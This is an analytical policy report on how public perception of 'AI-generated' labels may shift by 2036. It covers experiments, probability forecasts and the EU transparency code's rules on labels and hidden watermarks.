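Regulators have punished companies for exaggerating their use of AI. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a combined $400,000 over claims to use AI in ways that, according to the regulator, they did not. Later that year the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, acted against DoNotPay for advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work matched a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. The FTC asks advertisers, among other questions, whether their product does better than one without AI and whether it uses AI at all.

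Customers seem to mind more when a company falsely denies using AI than when it falsely claims to use it. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla asked 401 Americans to read about an invented health insurer whose cover was worse than they had hoped. The insurer either claimed to use AI or denied it, and then turned out to be telling the truth or lying. People judged it more harshly for a false denial than for an honest one, and felt more betrayed. Falsely claiming to use AI had no detectable effect, although with about 100 people per group the experiment could have missed effects smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations. Health insurance may also be a special case, because people may suspect that an insurer hides its use of AI to refuse claims.

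If the result holds for creative work, a writer caught lying about human authorship would be hurt more than a gadget maker caught lying about AI. That would discourage false use of human-made marks, but only among people who expect to be caught.

### What a human-made mark does to the AI label

A human-made mark and a compulsory AI label give buyers some of the same information. If every AI-made item carried its label, every unlabelled item would be human-made and the human-made mark would add nothing. The human-made mark is useful when many AI-made items go unlabelled.

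The earlier model can include this by adding m, the share of human-made items that carry a human-made mark. An unmarked item is one with neither mark, and:

chance that an unmarked item is human-made = (1 − p)(1 − m) ÷ [(1 − p)(1 − m) + p(1 − c)]

As before, suppose AI makes half of all items, 40% of those carry a label, and people rate known AI work 20 points below known human work. Everyone notices both marks and nobody lies:

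| Human-made items with the mark | Chance that an unmarked item is human-made | AI-labelled item compared with an unmarked one | Human-marked item compared with an unmarked one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 62.5% | −12.5 | +7.5 |
| 50% | 45.5% | −9.1 | +10.9 |
| 90% | 14.3% | −2.9 | +17.1 |

As more human makers adopt the mark, people think worse of unmarked work, so the remaining human makers have more reason to join. Meanwhile, buyers stop treating the AI label as a warning and start to ignore it. Eventually most unmarked work is AI-made, and buyers assume work is AI-made unless it carries the human mark. Human makers who can't afford the mark or have never heard of it lose out, because buyers mistake their work for AI's. Books are still close to the top row, since only a few thousand titles are certified, a tiny share of those on sale.

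Potters and organic farmers already advertise how they work, while factories don't have to stamp "machine-made" on ordinary mugs and ordinary carrots carry no notice about pesticides. *Dream machine* argues that "human-made" is becoming a luxury label, as "hand-made" did in the industrial age.

AI differs because the law also requires a label on the ordinary kind. Buyers who see "human-made" and "AI-generated" side by side may read them as a ranking, with AI as the cheaper kind. If this contrast widened the gap between known AI work and known human work from 20 points to 30, the AI label would still be a warning when half of human makers used their mark (−13.6 points), but not when 90% did (−4.3 points).

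The pattern that develops may depend on what each law covers. Under the European rules, a bookshop could have human-made seals on some books and no AI labels on the others, just as handmade mugs are often marked and factory-made ones are not. In China, a human-made mark on a serial would contrast directly with the compulsory notice on AI-made micro-dramas.

The comparison with organic food is weakest on enforcement. Organic certification has paid inspectors who can visit a farm, but nobody can reliably tell from a finished novel whether AI wrote it. Zhu points out that an unaudited claim becomes less trustworthy as it becomes more valuable, because more people gain by making it falsely. In the table, falsely marking AI work as human-made gains 7.5 points when hardly anyone uses the mark and 17.1 when nearly everyone does. If enough sellers lied, buyers would stop believing the mark, and honest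 makers would lose the advantage too.

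## What will "AI-generated" most likely mean by 2028, 2031 and 2036?

On pictures and reports of real events, the label will probably still be a warning in 2036. On art, entertainment and advertising, it will probably be a warning in 2028, but by 2036 it is almost as likely to be noise. On chatbots, it will most likely stay noise throughout. The label has a good chance of becoming an endorsement only on practical work, such as code, translation, mathematics and diagnosis, where the chance is about 39% by 2036.

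The probabilities are this reference's judgement, since nobody seems to have published odds for what the label will mean. They apply to an average adult in the United States, Britain or the European Union who sees a plain process label. The cut-offs for a warning and an endorsement are still label gaps of −0.1 and +0.1 standard deviations.

### A starting point from older marks

Eight of the marks described earlier, or groups of them, give a rough starting point for a forecast. The reputations of "Made in Germany" and "Made in Japan" improved, and that of South Korean goods has improved in part. China's reputation is unsettled, and goods from poor countries have mostly kept a bad one. Three American food labels (on meat, on genetically engineered food in Vermont, and on "bioengineered" food nationally) had little lasting effect or seem likely to have little.

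None of the eight clearly became an endorsement within ten years. If the German mark counts as noise at that stage, because British trade figures barely moved, there were four warnings, four cases of noise and no endorsements. Zero out of eight doesn't prove that a quick endorsement is impossible, so a common correction adds one imaginary case to each outcome:

- warning = 5 ÷ 11 = 45%
- noise = 5 ÷ 11 = 45%
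- endorsement = 1 ÷ 11 = 9%

AI labels became compulsory in 2025 and 2026, so these figures are a weak first guess for 2036. Germany and Japan are on the list because their rise made them famous, and the food labels are there because economists had sales data. The list treats the marks of dozens of poor countries as one, and counting each separately would make warnings far more common. The result for the national food label is based partly on researchers' predictions.

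### How fast opinion moved on earlier technologies

Opinion of a process can change quickly once it delivers something people want. In 1969 a majority of Americans told pollsters that producing test-tube babies was "against God's will", according to Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee*. The first such baby was born in July 1978. *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization* (Kiefer, 2003) reports from Gallup's records that, within two weeks, 60% of Americans favoured in vitro fertilisation (IVF), 28% opposed it and 53% said they would use it if they needed to. The two polls asked different questions, so the size of the change is uncertain.

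Later changes were slower. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* (Kovacs, Morgan and colleagues, 2003) followed Australian opinion through 14 polls. Approval of IVF for infertile married couples dropped by eight points after the first poll, perhaps because of bad publicity about discarded embryos, and then recovered and climbed. *15% of American adults have used online dating sites* (Smith, 2016) gives a similar series for online dating. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) and *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (Puma) describe surveys of drivers about self-driving cars by AAA, the American motoring association.

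| Technology | What people said | Earlier | Later | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IVF, Australia | They approve of it | 77% in 1981 | 86% in 2001 | 0.02 |
| Online dating, US internet users | It is a good way to meet people | 44% in 2005 | 62% in 2015 | 0.05 |
| Self-driving cars, US drivers | They are afraid to ride in one | 78% in early 2017 | about 60% in 2025 | 0.06 |

The last column is in standard deviations, assuming that opinions follow a bell curve and that each question divides the curve at a fixed point. If a label gap of −0.2 moved at these speeds, it would become too small to distinguish from noise in about two to six years, and the label would become an endorsement in about five to eighteen.

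The real pace could easily be slower, because these are technologies that people came to accept, at least partly. Americans were as worried about genetically modified food in 2017 as in 2014, and their opinion of AI in general has been flat since 2023. Opinion can also worsen suddenly. The share of drivers afraid of self-driving cars rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, according to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* (2023). Worry about privacy when buying online had mostly been falling since 2001, but it rose from 47% to 61% in 2007, a year of large data thefts, according to RCPmag's *Study* (2008). Each jump is about a third of a standard deviation, so one such year could undo five or more years of improvement.

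People also use things they distrust. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who had ever bought anything online rose from 22% in 2000 to 49% in 2007, but 75% of internet users still disliked giving out card numbers or personal details online.

Lab-grown diamonds may be the closest parallel to AI-made work, because the name describes a process and the stones are nearly identical to mined ones. JCK's *Lab-Grown Diamonds Take Command of the Engagement Ring Market* reports a survey of more than 10,000 American couples who married in 2025. Lab-grown stones made up 61% of engagement-ring purchases, up from an implied share of about 18% in 2020. But according to IDEX Online, couples spent an average of $4,300 on a lab-grown ring with a 2-carat stone and $7,000 on a natural one with a 1.6-carat stone, so the lab-grown ring cost roughly half as much per carat, ignoring the setting.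 If "AI-generated" went the same way, sales figures would suggest that buyers saw the label as an endorsement, but a test would show that they would still pay less for the same item if it carried the label.

### What pooled experiments show

The best evidence of a trend comes from Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, who pooled 440 results from 76,142 people. On average, people responded to AI 0.21 standard deviations less favourably than to a human doing the same thing. The detailed results, in *Descriptive Statistics*, divide the studies by period and by type of response:

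| Period | All responses | Judgements of ability | Feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.60 |
| 2020 onwards | −0.12 | +0.02 | −0.17 |

People seem to have stopped thinking AI was less able before they stopped disliking it. This fits the distinction between a believed quality gap and dislike of the process, and it means noise is a more likely outcome than we would expect from the older marks alone.

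If the trend had continued, the average would be above zero by now, but the trend probably hasn't continued. The newest studies in the pool date from 2023, and most of the pool concerns algorithms and assistants that make decisions or recommendations, so it is weak evidence about pictures and prose. Studies from different periods also tested different things.

Creative writing shows no such improvement. Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, describes 16 experiments by Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans, with 27,491 participants over about two years. People rated the same poem or story lower when they believed AI had written it, and the difference was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 experiments, according to *The authenticity penalty*. The researchers tried to remove the effect by having people read articles about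 how capable AI is, giving the AI a name and a gender, and presenting the story as a collaboration with a person, but none of these reliably helped.

However, *Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable penalty when people read identical short stories with different labels, and concludes that any penalty in that setting is probably small. Readers assumed that AI-labelled stories had taken far less time to write, and those who assumed less time enjoyed the stories less. People with negative attitudes to AI were less willing to recommend AI-labelled stories, while those with positive attitudes showed little or no penalty. The true effect on fiction is probably negative and fairly close to the −0.1 threshold.

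*Bias against artificial intelligence in visual art*, another pooled analysis, found that this bias moderately reduces how meaningful people find a work. The bias varied with viewers' age and the style of art, and the researchers doubt that it is a fixed feature of how people judge art.

### Where the comparison with older marks fails

AI improves much faster than an industry does. Japanese manufacturers took decades to go from making cheap toys to making respected cars, while an AI company can replace its product several times a year.

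This could turn the label into an endorsement sooner than the older marks suggest, but only where people notice the improvement and connect it with AI. Old work could also slow the change because it stays in circulation longer than old manufactured goods stay on sale. A clumsy AI picture from 2023 can appear in the same search results as this year's best.

"AI" also names a process, not a people. The label therefore avoids some sources of hostility, such as anger over another country's war, but nobody protects its reputation. German and Japanese exporters lost sales if their goods were bad, and shops stopped stocking the worst of them. Someone who posts a thousand poor AI pictures loses almost nothing but harms everyone whose work carries the same label.

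Some objections may remain however good AI gets. Better AI threatens more jobs and makes more convincing forgeries. It also needs less human effort, so if readers value a story partly for the time they imagine went into it, progress could widen the gap between how much they value human and AI stories. The diamond example suggests that some buyers will keep paying extra for the original process long after quality has stopped being an issue.

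Finally, one label covers both slop and excellent work. In *Unspectacular Feed*, 15 creators credited the AI they had used in a piece about an airstrike. Nine reported simulating the scene, two extending it, two improving the picture, one imitating a public figure and one cleaning up the sound. A viewer who saw only "AI-generated" could not tell whether the explosion was invented or the recording had just been cleaned up. If people form their opinion of the label from the average of the work that carries it, cheap and plentiful work will keep that opinion low.

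The label may even harm the best work most. *Beauty Is Human* suggests testing this, because people tend to attribute unlabelled pictures they like to human artists, and a label would stop them from doing so.

People read country-of-origin marks themselves, but AI agents may increasingly choose what people see and buy. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) reports that AI models rated creative writing lower when it carried an AI label, whichever model had written it. Their bias was about 26 percentage points, larger than the bias among human judges. If shopping agents or recommendation systems behave like this, creators could still lose their audience because of a label that people ignore.

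### What forecasters expect

Published forecasts mostly concern attitudes to AI in general. In *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, forecasters estimated that 19.3% of Americans will name AI or computer technology as the most important problem in January 2028. That would be a large share for one subject, so they evidently don't expect concern to ease soon.

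Experts also expect people to value AI more. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* asked experts how much American chatbot users would want, on average, to give up access for a month. The median expert said about $450 in 2026, and $1,500 in 2030 if AI progresses rapidly. A few heavy users push up those averages. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert expects AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030 and to be a daily companion to 15% of adults.

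Worry and use could therefore grow together, as they did with online shopping. Neither forecast is much evidence of whether someone will think less of a labelled picture, so they shift the probabilities only slightly, towards mixed feelings for some years.

### The probabilities

Each row of the table is based on a bell curve for the label gap, centred on a guess and with a spread that is larger for later years. The gap has about a two-in-three chance of lying within one spread of the guess. The share of the curve at −0.1 or below is the chance of a warning, the share at +0.1 or above is the chance of an endorsement, and the share in between is the chance of noise. Every outcome gets at least 1%.

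| Field | Year | Central guess | Spread | Warning | Noise | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures and reports of real events | 2028 | −0.22 | 0.10 | 88% | 11% | 1% |
| | 2031 | −0.20 | 0.13 | 78% | 21% | 1% |
| | 2036 | −0.17 | 0.16 | 67% | 28% | 5% |
| Art, entertainment and advertising | 2028 | −0.15 | 0.10 | 69% | 30% | 1% |
| | 2031 | −0.11 | 0.13 | 53% | 42% | 5% |
| | 2036 | −0.08 | 0.16 | 45% | 42% | 13% |
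| Practical work | 2028 | −0.04 | 0.13 | 32% | 54% | 14% |
| | 2031 | +0.02 | 0.15 | 21% | 49% | 30% |
| | 2036 | +0.05 | 0.18 | 20% | 41% | 39% |
| Chatbots and customer service | 2028 | −0.03 | 0.08 | 19% | 76% | 5% |
| | 2031 | −0.03 | 0.10 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| | 2036 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 25% | 59% | 16% |

The guesses and spreads are judgements, and a reader who disagrees can change them and recalculate.

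**Pictures and reports of real events.** Today's gap is roughly −0.15 to −0.3, and better AI gives viewers no reason to accept a picture of something that never happened. The label could become noise mainly through growing suspicion of unlabelled pictures, as in the earlier model. That may take a while, because research cited by Mitrevska and colleagues found that unlabelled items gain credibility even after researchers explain the labelling policy. The label has a small chance of becoming an endorsement in written news, where readers might one day trust AI to get figures right. Quality alone may not be enough, though. Dibia cites an older experiment in which readers rated computer-written news lower when they knew its origin, although it had scored higher for credibility when they didn't.

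**Art, entertainment and advertising.** The 2036 forecast ends close to the starting point taken from the older marks. Most of the movement comes from dilution, which cut the full gap from −0.2 to −0.125 in the earlier model's first example, and little comes from people changing their attitudes. The Raj experiments are the main reason the forecast doesn't move further towards zero. A separate forecast for China and South Korea, where people are more hopeful about AI, would be more favourable. Raising the central guess for 2036 by 0.05 to reflect this gives 33% warning, 46% noise and 21% endorsement, though the 0.05 is itself close to a guess.

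People already prefer AI for some practical tasks. *AI aversion or appreciation?*, which pooled 163 studies with 82,078 participants, found that people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. MIT Sloan's examples are predicting a product's sales and estimating the period of a painting. Code, translation and mathematics meet these conditions better each year, and users can often check the results.

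Diagnosis fits less well because patients want a doctor to consider their particular case. Zehnle and colleagues' results for healthcare averaged −0.19. The average for this field could therefore be noise even if mathematicians welcomed the label and patients disliked it.

Success could also make the label uninformative, because a notice that AI wrote a piece of software adds nothing if nearly everyone already assumes it. That assumption can spread fast among professionals. In *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026), a detector flagged virtually no reviews as AI-generated at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in 2022 and 2023, and substantially more after that. This is why the chance that the label will be an endorsement rises only from 30% in 2031 to 39% in 2036.

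**Chatbots and customer service.** Most people who type to a chatbot already know what it is, so a notice adds little. AI also compares well here because many customer-service questions don't need an expert. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, people preferred human experts to AI by 0.27 standard deviations but were indifferent between AI and non-experts. The notice is more likely to act as a warning on telephone calls, where a voice can pass for human until people are told otherwise, and in companionship, where people may want to feel that somebody cares.

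Beliefs about AI itself could change too. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked groups of experts what share of citizens, ten years after the first digital mind is created, will believe that digital minds exist. The group medians were between 55% and 66%. That date could be long after 2036, but the possible change in beliefs is one reason for a wider spread in the forecasts for later years.

### What would show the forecast right or wrong

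These guesses can be tested with a randomised experiment in 2028, 2031 and 2036, using national samples in several of the countries covered and several items in each field. Half of the participants should see the label in the size and position that publishers or platforms normally use. Groups of 800 would give a margin of error of about 0.1, which is too large for fields whose central guess is near −0.1. About 3,200 participants per version would halve the margin to 0.05.

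Researchers should fit the question to the field. For real events, they should ask people whether the thing shown happened. For art and entertainment, they should offer people the chance to buy the item, since what people say they like can differ from what they pay for. For practical work, they should measure whether people would rely on the result without asking a person to check it, and for customer service, whether people stay in the conversation or ask for a human.

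One result can't refute a forecast of 53%, but several together can. If the fields were independent, two or more endorsements in 2031 would have about a 5% chance, and warnings in all four fields about 2%. Either outcome would suggest that the whole approach was wrong. (The fields will probably move together to some extent, which makes both outcomes somewhat likelier than that.)

Some signs should change the probabilities before 2028:

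- **More doubt about genuine photographs.** On the Reddit forum that Elmas studied, the odds that members would mistake real material for AI rose by about 16% a month. If national samples began to show the same drift, the chance of noise for real events in 2031 should rise from 21% to perhaps 35%.
- **Voluntary labels on creative work.** If publishers or film studios began to advertise AI origin where no law required it, the chance of an endorsement in entertainment should at least double. Sellers have mostly done the opposite so far.
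- **Young adults' opinion.** Another two or three years of rising concern among Americans under 30 would justify moving about ten points from noise to warning for entertainment in 2036.
- **Beliefs about ability.** Gallup's respondents still rate AI below people more often than above them on every task. If that reversed for medical advice, an endorsement for practical work in 2036 would become more likely than not.
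- **A scandal.** A fatal misdiagnosis or a forged video that swung an election could do what crashes did to trust in self-driving cars. It should raise the chance of a warning in every field for a year or two. The effect might not spread evenly, though. According to AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026), Americans grew less comfortable with robotaxis over those years and more comfortable with driverless trains.

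## How should labelling rules allow for a change of meaning?

Most labelling rules treat the label as a warning that makers would rather leave off. The European rules would still work fairly well if people began to ignore the label, because they also require a hidden record in the content. They would work badly if the label became an endorsement, because they penalise leaving it off but not adding it falsely. The most sensible approach is probably to require hidden records in as much content as possible, require a prominent label only where content could deceive, and penalise false claims of both AI and human origin.

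Two documents add detail to the European rules. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), drafted by independent experts, is a voluntary guide to complying with them. The Commission approved the code on 8 July, according to the law firm Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), and reports that about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of that month. The Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain what the law covers, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle that.

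Each feature of a labelling rule has a different job depending on what the label means:

| Feature | If the label is a warning | If it is noise | If it is an endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording and icon | Separate small edits from full generation | Stay short and uniform | Name the AI system, so people can check |
| Prominence | Reach people before they believe the content | Save large notices for content that could deceive | Sellers will display it unprompted |
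| Scope | A broad duty penalises harmless work | A broad duty speeds up the fading | A broad duty is hardly needed |
| Machine-readable marks | Expose makers who omit the label | Preserve the record | Resist copying onto work AI didn't make |
| Penalties | Punish omission | Punish omission on deceptive content | Punish false labels |
| Review dates | Check whether honest makers lose out | Check whether people notice the label | Check whether sellers fake it |

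### Wording and icon

Signatories of the code must build their label around the capital letters "AI", or the local equivalent where language law requires it. The EU offers free icons that show the letters alone or with the word "generated" or "modified". In user tests across several member states, icons with an added word did significantly better on noticeability and clarity. The tests also covered trust, but the code reports no result for it.

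Smashing Magazine's *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling* (2026) points out that the sparkle symbol would have been ambiguous, because many products use it to advertise AI features. Plain letters are a better choice for a label whose meaning may change, since they don't imply that the content is good or bad.

According to the code, the label is meant to show that content has an artificial origin, not whether it is trustworthy. It is officially a process label, but viewers may keep reading it as a harm label because of where they see it. The neutral wording still has an advantage, because a harm label would be wrong on an accurate article and could never become neutral.

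The difference between "generated" and "modified" matters most while the label is a warning. One creator interviewed for *Unspectacular Feed* had used AI to extend magazine pictures to fit a layout. The creator hadn't disclosed these edits because they seemed minor, and worried that viewers would take a label to mean that AI had made the whole post.

More detail would help such creators. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that a generic "AI-generated" label often gives people too little information, but it also warned the code's drafters that too much can lead people to ignore warnings altogether. As a compromise, the code includes an optional second layer, which might explain, for example, that AI had altered a face.

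The visible label doesn't have to name the AI system, so it has the same weakness as "Foreign Made". Even the hidden data doesn't have to include the name, though the code encourages signatories to add it.

### Prominence and scope

Under the code, people must be able to recognise the label without clicking on anything or paying sustained attention. On a video, it must appear at the start and, where possible, at regular intervals, or at least after advertising breaks. Audio needs a spoken notice. The rules are looser for films, exhibitions and other creative works, which may carry the notice in the credits, on a ticket or in a leaflet.

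The European Commission doesn't accept a notice that people can easily overlook under normal conditions, such as one buried in the terms of use. Read literally, this test could mean that a label that passed in 2026 would fail in 2031 because viewers had grown used to it. The Commission was probably thinking of small print rather than habit, but the wording would give regulators a reason to ask for a new design. Making every label larger would be a poor answer, since people learn to ignore notices they see often.

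The Commission justifies the visible label's narrow scope by its purpose of reducing deception, impersonation and fraud. Within that scope, the Commission is strict. Content can need a label even if it could fool only the children or elderly people in the audience its maker should expect. Edited text loses its exemption if AI rewrites it after an editor has approved it.

For the same reason, some practical work is exempt even from the hidden mark, including source code, AI translations, and the outlines and heatmaps that software adds to medical scans. These exemptions make sense if the aim is to prevent deception. But the label is most likely to become an endorsement on practical work, so buyers of such work may one day want to check a claim that AI did it and find no official mark.

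### Does it matter if the label fades?

Under the code, most AI-made pictures, sound and video must carry two hidden marks: signed metadata, which shows whether anyone has tampered with it, and a watermark in the content itself. Plain text can't hold metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than about 150 words. Signatories must offer a detector for their marks, usually free of charge. If they replace the detector, the new version must still recognise the old marks, and a company that closes down must give its detector to the authorities. By 2 February 2027, signatories must have taken steps to make their watermark detectors compatible with one another.

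A good record could make it harmless for the public to stop noticing labels. Few shoppers read the batch code on a tin of food, but manufacturers can use it to trace a bad batch. Similarly, a court or a newspaper could use the record to check a suspicious clip in 2035, even if the public had ignored labels for years. This argument is convincing for an AI-made serial, because viewers lose nothing by overlooking the label.

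It is weaker for forged news, because a forgery posted the night before an election can do damage before anyone checks it. The Commission encourages platforms to stop stripping hidden marks from files but doesn't require them to. The record for text is especially weak. Signatories may let only verified experts use text detectors, because the results can mislead.

A label that people rarely read can also falsely reassure them if they still believe that fakes carry one. In focus groups held before the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, participants generally expected labels to help them recognise AI images and avoid deception, according to CISPA, a German research centre for information security. In the experiment, the labels did slightly more harm than good.

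On the earlier figures for searches on risky topics, if 11% of the posts are deepfakes and a third of those carry a label, about one unlabelled post in 13 is a deepfake. Without labels, it would be one post in nine. Labels therefore make unlabelled posts a little safer to believe, but people who assume that every unlabelled post is genuine will trust them much more than that small improvement justifies. Any reassurance from Vermont's food label was better founded, because the big companies did label their products.

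### When faking the label pays

The incentives reverse when the label gap changes sign:

- Leaving the label off pays if the loss from the label > chance of getting caught × cost of getting caught.
- Faking the label pays if the gain from the label > chance of getting caught × cost of getting caught + extra cost of doing the work without AI.

Article 50 sets no penalty for falsely labelling human work as AI-generated, because the Act's duty to label falls on deployers, who by definition use an AI system. Under the code, signatories should correct labelling errors, but it too binds them only as deployers. The main thing that would discourage false labelling is the extra cost of human work, since a person usually costs more than a machine.

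False claims about AI are therefore most likely where a seller has done little or no work, such as when the seller says AI checked a report that was never checked. But some companies pay people to do work that they attribute to AI. In April 2025, American prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with defrauding investors, alleging that workers overseas had completed purchases that the app was supposed to make automatically.

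People can also misuse the label while it is still a warning, by putting it on somebody else's genuine video to discredit it. *Unspectacular Feed* describes a related problem, the "liar's dividend", in which people escape blame by dismissing real evidence as AI-made. European law treats the main kinds of false signal differently:

| False signal | When it pays | AI Act, Article 50 | Other law that may apply |
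|---|---|---|---|
| AI deepfake without a label | Label is a warning | Fine | Consumer law, if it helps to sell something |
| AI-written novel sold as human-made | Label is a warning | Nothing | Consumer law, and trademark law if it misuses a seal |
| Genuine video labelled as AI to discredit it | Label is a warning | Nothing | Perhaps defamation law |
| Human work, or no work, sold as AI's | Label is an endorsement | Nothing | Consumer law |

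Consumer law fills much of the gap. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids businesses to mislead consumers about how a product was made if this is likely to affect a decision such as whether to buy it. It also forbids them to display a quality mark without permission. American regulators used similar powers against DoNotPay's "robot lawyer". But these laws apply to sellers, so they do not cover someone who mislabels a political opponent's video. A seller could also argue that origin made no difference to buyers, citing experiments like the one with computer games.

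China's measures go further by forbidding anyone to maliciously forge, alter, hide or delete the labels. Britain's 1887 Act would also have worked if the marks' reputations had reversed, since it covered an English knife stamped "Solingen" as well as a German one stamped "Sheffield". The EU could add a similar ban on knowingly false claims of AI or human origin. The ban would need to excuse honest mistakes, or people who are unsure whether an edit counts as AI use would stop labelling to be safe.

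The hidden marks are better protected against faking than the visible label. Signatories must test whether attackers can copy or alter a mark to misrepresent where content came from. But these tests don't stop someone from passing genuine work through an AI system to get an authentic mark.

### Four competing policies

The best argument for labelling everything is that nobody has to judge what might deceive. If everyone complied, people would know that unlabelled work was human-made, and good AI work would get credit for its quality. But compliance is far from complete, and people would soon stop noticing a label that appeared on half of new web articles. "Everything" is also hard to define. The Commission's examples of edits that need no hidden mark include removing red-eye and colouring a black-and-white photograph, and many people wouldn't call pictures edited in these ways AI-made. Stricter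 enforcement also makes it more tempting to leave the label off. In the earlier model, if AI makes half of all pictures, the loss from carrying a label rises from 12.5 points to 16.7 when compliance rises from 40% to 80%.

Labelling only what may mislead keeps the notice rare and gives people a reason to look at it. Legislators could even require the label whether or not AI was involved. The EU's Digital Services Act already lists prominent marks on deceptive pictures, sound and video among the steps that very large platforms can take against serious risks. These marks also cover forgeries made with ordinary editing software. But the maker decides whether content could deceive, and forgers won't label their own forgeries. The label would also keep a bad reputation, because people would mostly find it on content that nearly deceived them.

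Other people would rather certify human or authentic work, because honest makers, unlike forgers, want to prove their honesty. This becomes more practical as AI work spreads: if AI makes 90% of pictures, a human-made mark has to go on only 10 in every 100, while an AI label has to go on 90. But a witness who films a crime on an old phone has no certificate, so viewers might doubt the video. A certificate also doesn't guarantee truth. *Unspectacular Feed* notes that signed records can confirm a file's origin without establishing its accuracy, so a camera could certify a staged scene.

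The remaining option is to require hidden marks and let platforms decide what to show. If the label's meaning changed, a platform could redesign its notice or let users filter AI content without waiting for a new law. However, platforms may choose whatever is most profitable, and a poster or a radio programme has no platform to read its marks. Also, hidden marks alone don't satisfy the European duty to label deepfakes. The law firm Slaughter and May complains that the code leaves important questions open about AI content on social media.

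Hidden marks and narrow visible labels work well together, because the marks cover what the labels leave out. The EU has chosen roughly this combination. The biggest weakness of its rules is that platforms don't have to preserve the marks. Requiring them to do so would probably achieve more than requiring visible labels on more content. Certificates for human work can remain voluntary, as long as the law punishes false ones.

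### What to measure each year

According to the European Commission's question-and-answer page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the code will be reviewed at least every two years, so a review is due by June 2028. The guidelines have no fixed review date, but the Commission will revise them as soon as necessary in light of enforcement, court rulings and changes in technology, society and regulation. A change in the label's meaning could count as a change in society, but nobody is required to check whether the meaning has changed.

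The code's task force can update the icon, so the EU could respond to a fading label fairly quickly. Punishing false AI labels under the AI Act would need new legislation, which takes longer, so regulators should look for early signs. A few yearly measurements would show most of what they need:

| What to measure | How | What a change would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who notice the label | Show ordinary pages, then ask what people remember | A fall means the label is fading, whatever people think of AI |
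| Label gap in each field | Randomised test with the label at its normal size | A clearly positive gap makes faking worthwhile |
| What people think the label means | Ask them to explain it in their own words | More answers about quality than truth mean the message has changed |
| Suspicion of unlabelled work | Ask whether genuine, unlabelled photographs are AI-made | A rise means real evidence is losing credibility |
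| Missing and false labels | Upload marked files, and investigate a sample of labelled items | More false labels mean that faking pays |
| Voluntary AI labels | Count sellers who use one without having to | A rise is an early sign of an endorsement |

The Commission could repeat its icon tests every year, with the same icons, to see whether the answers change. The tests asked about authenticity, noticeability, understanding and trust, and the Commission has promised to publish the method. Regulators would still need to compare labelled items with unlabelled ones, and to pay people to investigate whether labels are true, since no detector can settle every case.

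They should also decide in advance what result would lead to action. Otherwise the outcome may depend on other pressures, as it did when a trade dispute ended American origin labels on beef and pork. The Commission could promise, for example, to propose penalties for false AI labels in any field where the label gap reached +0.1 in two successive years. If the true gap were zero, and each group had 800 people, about one in 2,000 pairs of surveys would trigger the promise. If the true gap were +0.15, about 70% of pairs would.
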